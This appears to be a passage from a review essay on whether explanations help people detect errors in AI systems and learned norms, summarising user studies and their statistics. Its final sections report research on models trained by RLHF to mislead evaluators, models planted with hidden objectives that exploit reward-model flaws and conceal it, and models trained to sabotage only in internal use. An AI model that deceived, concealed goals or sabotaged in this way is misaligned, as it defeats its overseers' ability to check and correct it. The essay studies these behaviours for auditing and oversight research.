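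Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023) combine a survey of this field with an experiment in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*. Participants guided a robot arm by hand while several interfaces conveyed what the robot was learning. They conclude that this feedback improved the interaction for both the people and the robot, and report from the wider literature that it can lead to better teaching and more trust. However, people can teach better by following the robot's hints without recognising a mistake in its objective.

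The same review describes an exoskeleton whose wearers try several ways of walking and give feedback on each. Wearers can feel whether a gait is uncomfortable, so they can notice errors much more easily than they could in a list of weights.

### When the judge is always right

In *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein propose a way to use explanations for both detection and correction. In their example, a car learns from drivers who always stop for people walking dogs. It might learn to stop for pedestrians with dogs, but not for a dog on its own. A tester picks a familiar situation, and the car gives its reward there and shows how much each feature contributes to it. If "dog" contributes little, the tester could notice the problem before the car meets a dog alone. If the tester rejects the explanation, the car offers one based on another reward function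 that fits the data, and the tester says which explanation is closer to the truth.

The paper reports no human participants in its experiments. It assumes that the tester always gives correct feedback and averages the results over 60 randomly generated runs. An earlier version, Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's *Verification and Learning Using Explanations* (2023), describes the feedback as human but also reports no participants.

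With perfect feedback, the results depended heavily on the kind of explanation. The table gives the average reward in two simulated worlds, one with dogs and pedestrians and one with lava that never appeared in training.

| Feedback used to learn the reward | Dogs and pedestrians | Lava |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None on explanations | −4.19 | −7.72 |
| Rankings of explanations that show each feature's direction | −2.01 | −2.50 |
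| Rankings of explanations that show only its size | −15.6 | −5.50 |
| True reward, for comparison | −2.00 | −2.50 |

If an explanation shows only how much each feature matters, people can see that lava is important but not whether the agent should seek or avoid it. Even someone who never makes a mistake will approve a bad objective if the explanation leaves out what makes it bad. In the world with dogs, learning from these explanations produced a much worse result than using no explanations.

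Real testers also make mistakes, and when the reward is linear, a single mistaken approval would leave the algorithm with the wrong objective. In that case, the more detailed explanation is the list of weights, which is the same in every situation, so approving it once means approving the whole reward. The algorithm then treats the approved explanation as exactly right and stops looking for alternatives.

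Mistaken rankings would also cause trouble. The linear version gives zero probability to any reward that conflicts with a ranking, so one wrong answer can rule out the intended reward for good. The experiments used 64 rankings for linear rewards. If someone ranked each pair correctly 99% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one mistake would be:

1 − 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 0.47

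The version for non-linear rewards penalises such conflicts without forbidding them, so a mistake would do less damage there. But both versions assume that a tester can tell a good explanation of a reward from a bad one. In the hungry-and-thirsty experiment, more than half of the trained people submitted faulty rewards that they had written themselves. The simulations show how much a perfect judge could achieve with these explanations, but a study with people would be needed to measure how far real judges fall short.

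### When the person is the one who is mistaken

A robot can also use explanations to correct a person's view of the reward. In *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning*, Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes designed a robot that compares a person's actions with those of simulated players who each know only part of the reward. The robot finds the best match, works out which missing part would help the person most, and explains that part.

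They tested it on 26 people who filled in a colour version of Sudoku alongside a robot. When someone was about to make a move that would leave the puzzle unsolvable, the robot warned them. For one group, it also said which rule the move would eventually break. Eight of ten games failed with the warning alone, compared with two of ten when the robot also gave the reason. If the reason had made no difference, a gap this large would arise only about 2% of the time. Several people who heard only the warning said they hadn't trusted it because it came without a reason.

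One participant who heard the robot's reasons wrote that its advice "made me question my understanding of the game." This doubt was useful because the robot had the correct rules and all the solutions. A robot that had learned the wrong objective would treat its owner's correct view as a mistake and could give an equally clear reason for changing it.

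## How often do explanations raise confidence in something wrong?

Explanations sometimes make people more willing to accept something wrong, but the size of the effect varies widely. When people judged a language model's answers to science and mathematics problems, they accepted 54% of the wrong answers if they saw only the answer, and between 47% and 58% if they also saw an explanation. In a study of a biased system for bail decisions, 9% of the law students who read its actual rules would have deployed it, compared with 88% of those who read a summary that left out race and gender. Most of the available rates come from people checking answers and predictions. Nobody appears to have measured a comparable rate for a learned objective or norm.

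Most of these studies also recorded what people accepted, not how confident they felt. Research on rules and norms offers only hints. For example, experts in formal methods were about equally confident in their right and wrong judgments of formulas, and justifications preserved people's trust in robots whose choices they disagreed with.

### A summary that left out race and gender

*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) is the study that comes closest to testing a misleading list of norms. The researchers set out to build a system that people would reject if they knew how it worked, and then to get people to approve it by showing them summaries that looked accurate. The system predicts whether a defendant released on bail will flee or commit another crime.

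The study recruited 47 law students who had at least some familiarity with bail decisions. The students went through 37 facts recorded about each defendant and marked which ones a system for bail decisions should use or ignore. They objected most to the use of race and gender. They most wanted the system to use whether the defendant had been in jail before and whether they had previously failed to appear in court.

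Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a system that did the reverse. They used court records of about 32,000 defendants to produce a set of if-then rules that relied on race and gender and ignored the two facts the students most wanted it to use. One rule classed African American men who paid no rent as risky. The rules correctly classified 83% of the defendants in a test set.

The same method produced three summaries of the system, also written as if-then rules. A summary's fidelity is the share of defendants for whom it gives the same prediction as the system. Each of 41 students saw either the system's actual rules or one summary, and said whether they would trust the system enough to deploy it.

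| What students read | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and court history | Fidelity | Would deploy the system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9% |
| Summary | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Summary | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Summary | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, but a gap as large as 9% versus 88% would arise by chance only about one time in a thousand. The difference between 70% and 88% could easily be due to chance. The reasons students gave were mostly about whether race and gender appeared. They had been warned that the explanations showed only correlations, but this did little to protect them.

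A summary can match a system's decisions closely without mentioning what the system relies on, because other facts carry much of the same information. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that this can happen even when the summary matches every decision. In their proof, two features always have the same value, and the system uses one while the summary cites the other.

High fidelity is also easy to achieve when the bad behaviour is rare. If the shopping robot steals on one trip in 200, the summary "it never leaves with unpaid goods" has a fidelity of 99.5%, higher than any of the three summaries in the experiment.

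No group in the experiment judged the system without a description, so the 79-point difference compares a misleading summary with full disclosure. It doesn't show how much more students trusted the system with the summary than they would have with no explanation. Every group also judged the same bad system, so the experiment didn't measure a false alarm rate. Some students might have rejected any rules that mentioned race, including rules that used it to correct a known bias.

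Lakkaraju and Bastani also deliberately left race and gender out of the misleading summaries, so their result shows how people react to such an omission, but not how often an ordinary method of summarising would make one. And the students already knew what to look for. Full disclosure would protect the shopping robot's owner less if the owner thought the clause about staff was a harmless detail.

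In a small follow-up, six other students from the original 47 could explore different summaries of the system, which can show, for example, how it treats defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the system.

### Explanations of a language model's answers

The false-trust study by Palod and colleagues included a group that saw only the answers, half of which were wrong, without explanations. Each of the other four groups also saw the model's raw reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. Another model wrote the arguments afterwards, so they did not describe how the first model had reached its answer.

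| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust rate | Sensitivity (d′) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Raw reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 |

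The d′ values are calculated from the two acceptance rates. In Palod and colleagues' study, the group without explanations had the highest false trust rate, although they write in their introduction that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation. They acknowledge the group's high rate in a footnote, and suggest that people who know little about a subject can't tell right answers from wrong ones when they see only the answers.

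The measures can move in opposite directions. People who read the one-sided argument accepted four percentage points more of the wrong answers, but 14 points more of the right ones. They therefore approved more mistakes, but a smaller share of the answers they accepted was wrong.

None of these differences is large enough to rely on. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the standard error of a difference between two groups is about seven percentage points. The one-sided argument's four extra points are well below one standard error, and the seven-point drop with arguments for and against is about equal to one. Palod and colleagues say that only the arguments for and against genuinely improved people's ability to tell right from wrong answers, but the raw reasoning did at least as well by d′. People seem to have judged better with either of these than with the answer alone, but even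 these gains could be due to chance.

Explanations did little to protect people who said they couldn't solve a problem. When these people saw only the answer, 54% of the answers they accepted were wrong. The figure was also 54% when they saw a one-sided argument, compared with 44% when they saw the raw reasoning and 46% when they saw arguments for and against.

People accepted 87% of answers when they found the raw reasoning helpful and 36% when they didn't. They also judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (56%, compared with 67%). Finding the reasoning helpful may have led people to accept the answer, but people who had already decided that an answer was right may also have been more likely to find its reasoning helpful.

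### Advice that people can follow or ignore

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations help people catch an AI assistant's mistakes on three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was correct on about 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions, roughly as often as people working alone. Each group had about 100 people.

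The comparison group saw the AI's recommendation and how confident it was. Other groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. For the logic questions, a researcher wrote the explanations as short arguments, including plausible ones for wrong answers.

Explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy in any of the tasks. With beer reviews, for instance, people were right 89% of the time without explanations and 88% of the time with highlights supporting the recommended answer. But explaining the AI's recommendation tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, explanations made people less accurate on beer reviews and logic questions, and about 5% more accurate on book reviews.

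Because the AI was usually right about the reviews, a one-point gain on its correct recommendations would cancel a loss of just over five points on its mistakes.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, correct or not. The book reviews are an exception, possibly because the AI's obvious mistakes taught people to rely on it less. Most people working alone could recognize those mistakes, and people learned after each review whether they had been right.

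In a later study, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, 2025) recorded people's own answers before showing them the AI's. The 283 people they analysed predicted whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. The AI was right about 11 of the students. When the AI disagreed with someone's first answer, they switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong.

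These two rates don't show what explanations added, because they include 72 people who saw none. Spillner and colleagues also modelled how explanations affected the odds of switching. Highlighting the important facts about a student made no significant difference. Bar charts multiplied the odds by 4.9 and written explanations by 6.5, with wide margins of error (about 2 to 22 for the written ones). If 30% of people would switch without an explanation, a 6.5-fold increase in the odds would raise this to about 74%.

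The figure of 6.5 applies to people with no previous experience of AI. For those with experience, the same model implies that written explanations multiplied the odds by only about 1.8. The model also combines cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so it measures how much explanations persuaded people, not how often they misled them. When Spillner and colleagues separated the cases, inexperienced people who read written explanations switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong. The explanations had made them more willing to follow the AI, but they could hardly tell when it was right. Experienced people who saw bar charts switched slightly more often when the AI was wrong (59%) than when it was right (53%).

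These groups are also hard to compare because they used different AIs. The people without explanations took part in the first round of the study, and those who saw text or bar charts took part in the second. The two AIs were equally accurate, but they may have made different mistakes, and people accept some mistakes more readily than others. Spillner and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory.

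The researchers had planned to study something else, but found that many participants barely looked at the explanations. In the second round, they hid an instruction in one explanation, telling participants to choose the answer that the AI had not recommended. Among those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the instruction. They had all chosen the AI's answer before seeing the explanation, so they had little reason to read on. An owner who already believes that a robot has learned the right norm may skip its explanation for the same reason.

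People who use explanations may differ from those who don't. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on the AI also used its explanations slightly more often (r = 0.26), whereas people who checked the underlying evidence tended to rely on the AI less. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". This suggests that distrust can lead to checking as well as result from it, so we can't conclude from the correlation that explanations caused the reliance.

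### Doctors who agreed with a model more often than it was right

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten images each. A model suggested a diagnosis and listed the medical features it had detected, such as "plaque" or "scale". The doctors could change these features and see whether the suggestion changed. They agreed with the model 81% of the time, although it was right on only 70% of the images.

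This gap of 11 percentage points doesn't measure overreliance. The 81% includes agreement with suggestions that the model made after a doctor had changed its features. The doctors agreed with the first suggestion 77.5% of the time. More importantly, agreement and accuracy can be equal even if a doctor follows many wrong suggestions and rejects as many right ones.

The doctors' own accuracy, 78.3%, makes a rough estimate possible. Suppose they chose between only two diagnoses, malignant and benign. Let x be the share of the model's right suggestions that they followed, and y the share of its wrong ones:

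0.7x + 0.3y = 0.775 (agreement)

0.7x + 0.3(1 − y) = 0.783 (accuracy)

Then x is about 0.90 and y about 0.49, so the doctors followed roughly half of the wrong suggestions. All the doctors saw explanations, so we can't tell how much the explanations contributed to this.

When doctors changed a feature, they agreed with the model's first suggestion about that image 66% of the time, compared with 82% when they changed nothing. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that changing features helped the doctors calibrate their trust. The doctors may instead have changed features when they already had doubts.

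A second experiment by the same team included a group without explanations. In it, 104 people played blackjack with suggestions from either an accurate model or a less accurate one. Showing people what the model had detected in the cards made them agree with it more often (p = .036), but also made their moves more accurate (p = .042). With the less accurate model, agreement rose from 70% to 74% and accuracy from 78% to 81%. The explanations therefore seem to have done more good than harm, although these averages don't show how people did when the model was wrong. Both p values come from one-tailed tests, which make it easier to reach significance. Adding options for changing the model's inputs did not significantly improve accuracy.

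### When training rewards persuasion

The people who wrote or generated the explanations in these studies were mostly not trying to make wrong answers convincing, but training can push a language model to do this without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model to score well on a reward model, which predicts human approval. If people sometimes approve convincing mistakes, the learned objective will reward those mistakes too.

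*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared how often people approved a model's wrong outputs before and after RLHF. In one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to check the model's answer to a question about a long passage, along with its argument for that answer. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether the model's program was correct, and could write tests for it.

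| Task and training signal | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, with a reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, with a general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Each comparison covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the number of errors can't explain the increase. The model's actual accuracy barely improved. People also became more confident in their mistakes, and on the reading task they more often gave wrong answers the highest confidence rating. They spent at least as much time checking as before, so they hadn't simply become careless.

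The errors in the arguments had become harder to spot. Before training, the model's arguments sometimes supported one answer at the start and the other by the end. After training, they were more consistent, and some supported wrong answers with invented statistics. The model's wrong programs also became harder to read and more often passed all the tests that people wrote. When the researchers instead trained a model directly on correctness, its wrong outputs misled people far less often.

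This experiment compares two versions of a model, not answers with and without an explanation. Everyone saw an argument on the reading task, so the increase shows that the quality of the argument matters, but not what would have happened without one. For programming, Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed two simple tests, which only approximates human approval.

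Palod and colleagues suspect that similar training made their one-sided arguments persuasive, but they did not compare models with and without it. Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that a language model's explanations made people rely more on both its right and its wrong answers, as Bansal and colleagues had described for older systems. People relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or its explanation showed inconsistencies. Bo and colleagues tested several ways to reduce overreliance, which worked but did not make people better at relying on the model only when they should.

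### Averages across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of the two did better alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

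*AutoAnalysis* (2026) later found a larger shortfall of 0.35 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.52). Its AI agents find studies, extract the results and update the analysis as new experiments appear, following a plan that the researchers registered in advance. The ranges of the two estimates overlap, so there is no clear sign that the shortfall has grown.

Both averages compare working together with working alone, so neither measures the effect of explanations. A shortfall can also arise when people reject good advice. In Spillner and colleagues' study, people kept their own wrong answer about half the time when the AI had offered the right one. The averages show that adding a person to an AI system does not reliably improve its decisions. The separate experiments are better evidence about what explanations do.

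### The rates side by side

| Study and task | What was wrong | Comparison | Effect on acceptance or accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lakkaraju and Bastani: bail system | Rules used race and gender | Actual rules | Willingness to deploy rose from 9% to 70% or 88% when summaries omitted race and gender |
| Palod and colleagues: science and mathematics | Half of the answers | Answer only | Wrong answers accepted went from 54% to between 47% and 58% |
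| Bansal and colleagues: reviews and logic | About 16% of reviews and 35% of logic answers | Recommendation with confidence | When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell on two tasks and rose by 5% on one |
| Spillner and colleagues: students dropping out | 4 of 15 predictions | Prediction only | Odds of switching to the AI's answer, right or wrong, rose up to 6.5 times |
| Furby and colleagues: skin conditions | 3 of 10 suggestions | None | Agreement was 81%, with a model that was right 70% of the time |
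| Furby and colleagues: blackjack, less accurate model | Some suggested moves | Suggested move only | Agreement rose from 70% to 74% and accuracy from 78% to 81% |
| Wen and colleagues: reading and programming | All outputs counted | Same model before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved rose by 18 to 24 percentage points |

Averaging these effects would be meaningless because deciding to deploy a bail system is very different from accepting a chemistry answer. The comparison groups also range from people who knew exactly how a system worked to people who knew only its answer. The largest increases come from a summary designed to mislead and from a model trained to win approval. How often explanations raise confidence in something wrong in everyday use would depend on how often people see explanations like these, which nobody knows.

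Explanations also reduced errors in some studies, so citing only the studies in which people were misled would exaggerate the danger. Explanations reduced errors on book reviews in Bansal and colleagues' study, and people in Palod and colleagues' study accepted somewhat fewer wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides. Bansal and colleagues also gave people arguments for the two most likely answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then followed its uncertain recommendations less often, although their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. In the coffee-making game, pictures of what the agent would have needed to see helped many more people diagnose a failure.

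Even a well-run experiment can't show how often an explanation changes someone's mind for the worse if it compares separate groups, because it measures only the net effect. In Palod and colleagues' study, people accepted 54% of wrong answers without an explanation and 58% with a one-sided argument. The argument might have led people to accept a wrong answer they would otherwise have rejected in 4% of cases, and never had the opposite effect. But it could also have done so in 46% of cases and led people to reject a wrong answer they would otherwise have accepted in 42%, which would produce the same four-point rise.

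Researchers could narrow the range by having the same people judge an answer twice, first with only the AI's recommendation and then with its explanation added. Some participants might change their minds just because they were asked again, so another group would have to answer twice without an explanation. Spillner and colleagues recorded people's first answers but showed them the AI's prediction and explanation together, so the changes in participants' answers combine the effects of both.

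## When does an explanation help people reject an error?

Whether an explanation exposes a mistake or hides it may depend mainly on how easily it lets people check the AI's answer. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve people's decisions only to the extent that they help people verify that answer. An explanation has to make checking the answer much easier than working it out from scratch, but it doesn't have to prove the answer.

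### Checking an answer and finding one

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. If an AI says that there is a way out, people can trust it or search the maze themselves. If the AI also draws a route, they can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to problems in computer science whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. The check can confirm the AI's claim but can't disprove it, because the maze may have a way out even if the drawn route crosses a wall.

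Most explanations that researchers have tested don't let people check the AI's answer without doing the whole task. Suppose an AI wrongly calls a film review positive and highlights a phrase praising the special effects. The phrase sounds positive, so readers have to read the rest of the review to discover that the critic thought the film was terrible. But if the question is where Einstein was born, and the AI highlights "born in Ulm" in a trusted source, readers can check the answer from those words alone.

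An explanation can also show that an AI's reasoning is bad, as when a program diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld think this rarely helps, because an AI often has a plausible reason for a wrong answer and sometimes a bad reason for a right one. Even people who correctly reject an answer still have to find the right one. In one of their examples, an AI is right 10% of the time, and its explanations always reveal when. Someone who solves 80% of the problems alone would then get:

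0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82

Perfect detection raises this person's accuracy by only two percentage points.

Fok and Weld classified 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. They judged that it did in five cases, and in all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. Only three of the other 24 showed this advantage, and those three also showed it when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The studies were already published, so knowing the results could have influenced Fok and Weld's judgments about which explanations allowed verification.

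### Larger mazes and harder explanations

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested a similar idea experimentally. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against what they stand to gain, though not always consciously. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested one. It was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants also saw the AI's route, which went through a wall whenever its suggestion was wrong.

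| What varied | People | Effect on acceptance of wrong suggestions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size of the maze | 340 | A highlighted route reduced it in the largest mazes (50 × 50), but not detectably in smaller ones (10 × 10 and 25 × 25) |
| Form of the explanation | 340 | It was higher when the route appeared as a list of directions ("left, up, right") than when the maze showed it as a line |
| Visibility of the mistake | 286 | It was lowest when the line turned blue after crossing a wall |
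| Pay | 114 | It was lower when each right answer earned 50 cents instead of 1 cent |

The first three comparisons share many participants, so they are not independent. The maze-size result supports the account best, because the highlighted route helped only in the mazes that were hardest to solve. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also expected it to help in the medium mazes.

The written directions described the same route as the highlighted line but did no better than no explanation. People had to trace the directions through the maze step by step, which took much of the effort the explanation was supposed to save. The English translations of rules in the capture-the-flag experiment may have failed for a similar reason, because readers still had to work out which routes the rules allowed.

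None of the 15 people who saw the line turn blue accepted a wrong suggestion. Each saw three wrong suggestions, so there were only 45 chances to make this mistake, and the true rate could be as high as about 6%.

In the largest mazes, the highlighted route also made people more accurate overall, so general suspicion of the AI can't explain the benefit. Because the AI was right four times out of five, people would have been less accurate if they had rejected its suggestions indiscriminately.

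The result for pay shows why people might reasonably skip a check. If checking always leads to the right answer, it changes the outcome only in the one maze out of five where the AI is wrong. A check is therefore worth an average of 10 cents when a right answer earns 50 cents, and a fifth of a cent when a right answer earns 1 cent. Similarly, a robot's owner who believes learned norms are nearly always right has little incentive to check one unless a mistake would have serious consequences.

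In a final experiment, 76 people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand and on explanations for harder mazes. They therefore preferred the kinds of explanations that had helped people in the other experiments, unlike the people who judged meals with ingredient lists. This may be because people can tell whether following a line saves them effort, but not whether a list of ingredients makes them more accurate.

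These mazes were unusually favourable to explanations because every mistake took the same form, a line through a wall, and participants had practised with feedback. Someone checking a learned norm doesn't know what form a mistake will take.

### Making people engage

When an explanation takes a lot of work to check, designers can try to make people check it anyway. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) on cognitive forcing, which means designing a system to make people think before they accept its advice, for example by having them wait to see an explanation. Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, and participants performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least. But it also made people less likely to follow the AI when it was right, so part of the reduction may have come from a general reluctance to agree.

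Another approach is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer, so that they have their own answer to compare it with. But many of Spillner and colleagues' participants decided first and still ignored the explanation.

Drawing routes before judging a rule is another way to force people to engage, but it did not significantly improve accuracy in the experiment by Hurley and colleagues. Fourteen participants said afterwards that they found the task confusing or frustrating. Eight of them had drawn routes without feedback, five had drawn none, and one had drawn routes with feedback. Feedback may therefore make this kind of work more tolerable, though these numbers are small.

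People might also engage more with some kinds of explanation than with others. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared seven kinds with no explanation, in a study of 286 people. Participants read a short paragraph and answered a multiple-choice question about it, with a suggestion from a virtual agent. The researchers prepared all the explanations by hand. People gave three kinds significantly higher ratings for explainability than they gave tables of probabilities:

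- a description of how the situation would have to change for another answer to be right
- a sentence naming the most relevant feature
- examples of similar cases with their answers

People who rated the agent as more explainable also trusted it more (p < .0001) and performed better (p = .01). But participants saw the right answer and their running score after every question, and completed the survey at the end. Doing well may therefore have led them to rate the agent highly, rather than good explanations improving their performance. Silva and colleagues did not set out to test the direction of causation. They also found that explanations did not change how often people complied with the agent's suggestions, so the explanations people preferred may not have affected which suggestions they accepted.

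*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) is a more recent attempt to make people think about a robot's behaviour. Participants watch demonstrations that teach them, for instance, how large a penalty a robot assigns to going through mud. Those in one group then predict what the robot will do in new surroundings, those in another explain its behaviour to themselves, and those in a third work with erroneous examples. The study measures how well people can predict the robot's behaviour, not whether they approve of it.

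### Why a norm is hard to check

A listed norm takes seconds to read. According to the verifiability account, however, what matters is how long it takes to check, and that means considering everything the norm allows. A norm is too permissive if there is some course of action τ such that:

τ obeys the norm, and τ is unacceptable

A person can reject the norm after seeing one such τ, but to approve the norm they must be confident that none exists. An explanation can therefore make it much easier to reject a bad norm than to approve a good one. If the shopping robot showed its owner a picture of itself leaving an unattended shop with goods it hadn't paid for, and said that its norm allowed this, the owner would see the problem. A picture of the robot paying at a staffed till would be very little evidence that the norm was good.

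Fok and Weld argue that an explanation of a single answer can be useful even if it misrepresents how the AI reached that answer. For example, a route through a maze is easy to check even if the AI found the exit some other way. Their argument covers only decisions about single cases, not auditing, so it needs some adjustment for learned norms. Accuracy matters more for norms because a robot will act on the norm it has learned, even if its explanation is wrong. The law students who read a bail system's misleading rules could have checked every rule they saw without discovering that the system used race and gender.

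For simple norms, a different layout could make checking easier. The shopping robot's learned norm gives these results when it leaves the shop holding an item:

| | Staff watching | Nobody watching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Item bought | allowed | allowed |
| Item not bought | forbidden | allowed |

The mistake is in the bottom right cell, and an owner could probably find it faster in the table than by thinking through the sentence. But the table is small because the norm involves few conditions and applies to one moment at a time. Ten yes-or-no conditions would produce 1,024 combinations, and a norm about the order of events would need whole sequences instead of cells. Someone would then have to choose which cases to show, and could leave out the one that reveals the mistake.

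### Proposals for checking rules

Siu and colleagues found that people judged only 45% of rules correctly, and proposed several ways to help. One is to show people several rules and ask which is valid, instead of asking whether a single rule is valid. People could then no longer approve every rule they saw, and comparing rules might draw their attention to the part that matters. If the owner saw "never leave holding an unbought item" beside "never leave holding an unbought item while staff are watching", the extra clause would be easy to notice.

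People may still choose wrongly when they compare alternatives. Reinforcement learning practitioners who read pairs of reward functions chose the better one only 65% of the time. Someone also has to supply the alternatives. If every rule on the list had the same fault, people would need the option of rejecting them all, and they might again tend to approve a faulty rule.

Siu and colleagues also suggest showing examples of behaviour alongside a rule. Participants in the route-drawing experiment had to invent their own examples, and often missed the revealing ones. Hurley and colleagues therefore suggest having a program generate edge cases. Signal temporal logic makes this possible because it can measure how narrowly a route obeys a rule. If an agent must always stay in columns above 3, for example, the margin is:

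smallest column number on the route − 3

A program could search for varied routes with margins close to zero and show them to people. This would suit a rule with a badly chosen distance or time limit. It would be less useful for the shopping robot, whose conditions are either true or false and so have no margin.

If the learner's candidate norms included both the intended norm and the mistaken one, Roy and Huang's method could prompt the owner to judge whether leaving an unattended shop without paying was acceptable, which is much easier than judging a rule. Roy and Huang leave a study with human users, and a version that allows for wrong answers, to future work.

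The remaining proposal is to train people differently. Siu and colleagues point out that experts in formal methods mostly practise constructing rules, and suggest that experience of how people break rules might be more useful. They recommend learning from how auditors, quality inspectors and lawyers are trained. Hurley and colleagues wonder whether lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants would do better than laypeople or logicians. This would be fairly easy to test, but the experiment should include plenty of sound rules, because people whose job is to find loopholes may also see them where there are none.

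### Searching for a hidden objective

Auditors choose what to examine and don't usually rely on the explanation they are given. They can test a system in situations that its explanation doesn't cover. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue for a broader move towards testing, with experts checking a system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes. They criticise explanations that come from a simpler model built to approximate the original. They reason that if the simpler model matched the original perfectly, the original would not have been a black box, so the explanation must be inaccurate or of unknown accuracy.

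Their criticism excludes systems that people can interpret directly, so it doesn't apply to a robot that lists the norms it actually follows. Testing the shopping robot's outputs would expose its mistake only if someone thought to test it without the staff.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that Marks and colleagues reported earlier that year, in which four teams of people investigated a language model with a deliberately planted objective. Its developers had trained it to exploit systematic flaws in the reward models used for RLHF, and to conceal that it was doing so. The exercise is closer to the problem of a mistaken learned objective than most of the experiments with explanations, because the investigators had to discover a goal that the model would not reveal. But it included no sound model, so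 it can't provide a false alarm rate, and four teams are too few to estimate a detection rate.

Asking a model for an explanation may not be enough, as a later set of test models shows. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or secret loyalty to a country. The models' answers don't reveal these behaviours when someone asks about them directly. The investigator was an AI agent with auditing tools, so its results are weak evidence about human ability. Its success depended heavily on how the models were trained. It had more difficulty with models trained on demonstrations than with those trained on synthetic documents, and further training against detection made the task harder still.

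In 2026, the AI company Anthropic tested its own audits on three models that it had trained to sabotage its work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. The models did this when Anthropic used them internally but generally not elsewhere, so an auditor who tested them outside that setting would see mostly ordinary behaviour. Anthropic had not trained them to hide their sabotage, so they were probably easier to catch than a model that had learned to do so.

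According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, two main problems with audits of language models are that they take a lot of researchers' time and that it is hard to know whether they have found everything. Once an auditor finds a fault, other people can often check it quickly by looking at an example of it. An audit that finds nothing gives them no example to check, so its value depends on how often similar audits find faults that exist.

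Planted objectives can help researchers estimate this. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden objective, and that audits find half of these objectives and never raise a false alarm. The chance that a model has a hidden objective after an audit has found nothing is:

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 0.053

The audit would have reduced the risk from 10% to about 5%. If natural faults are harder to find than planted ones, the remaining risk would be higher.
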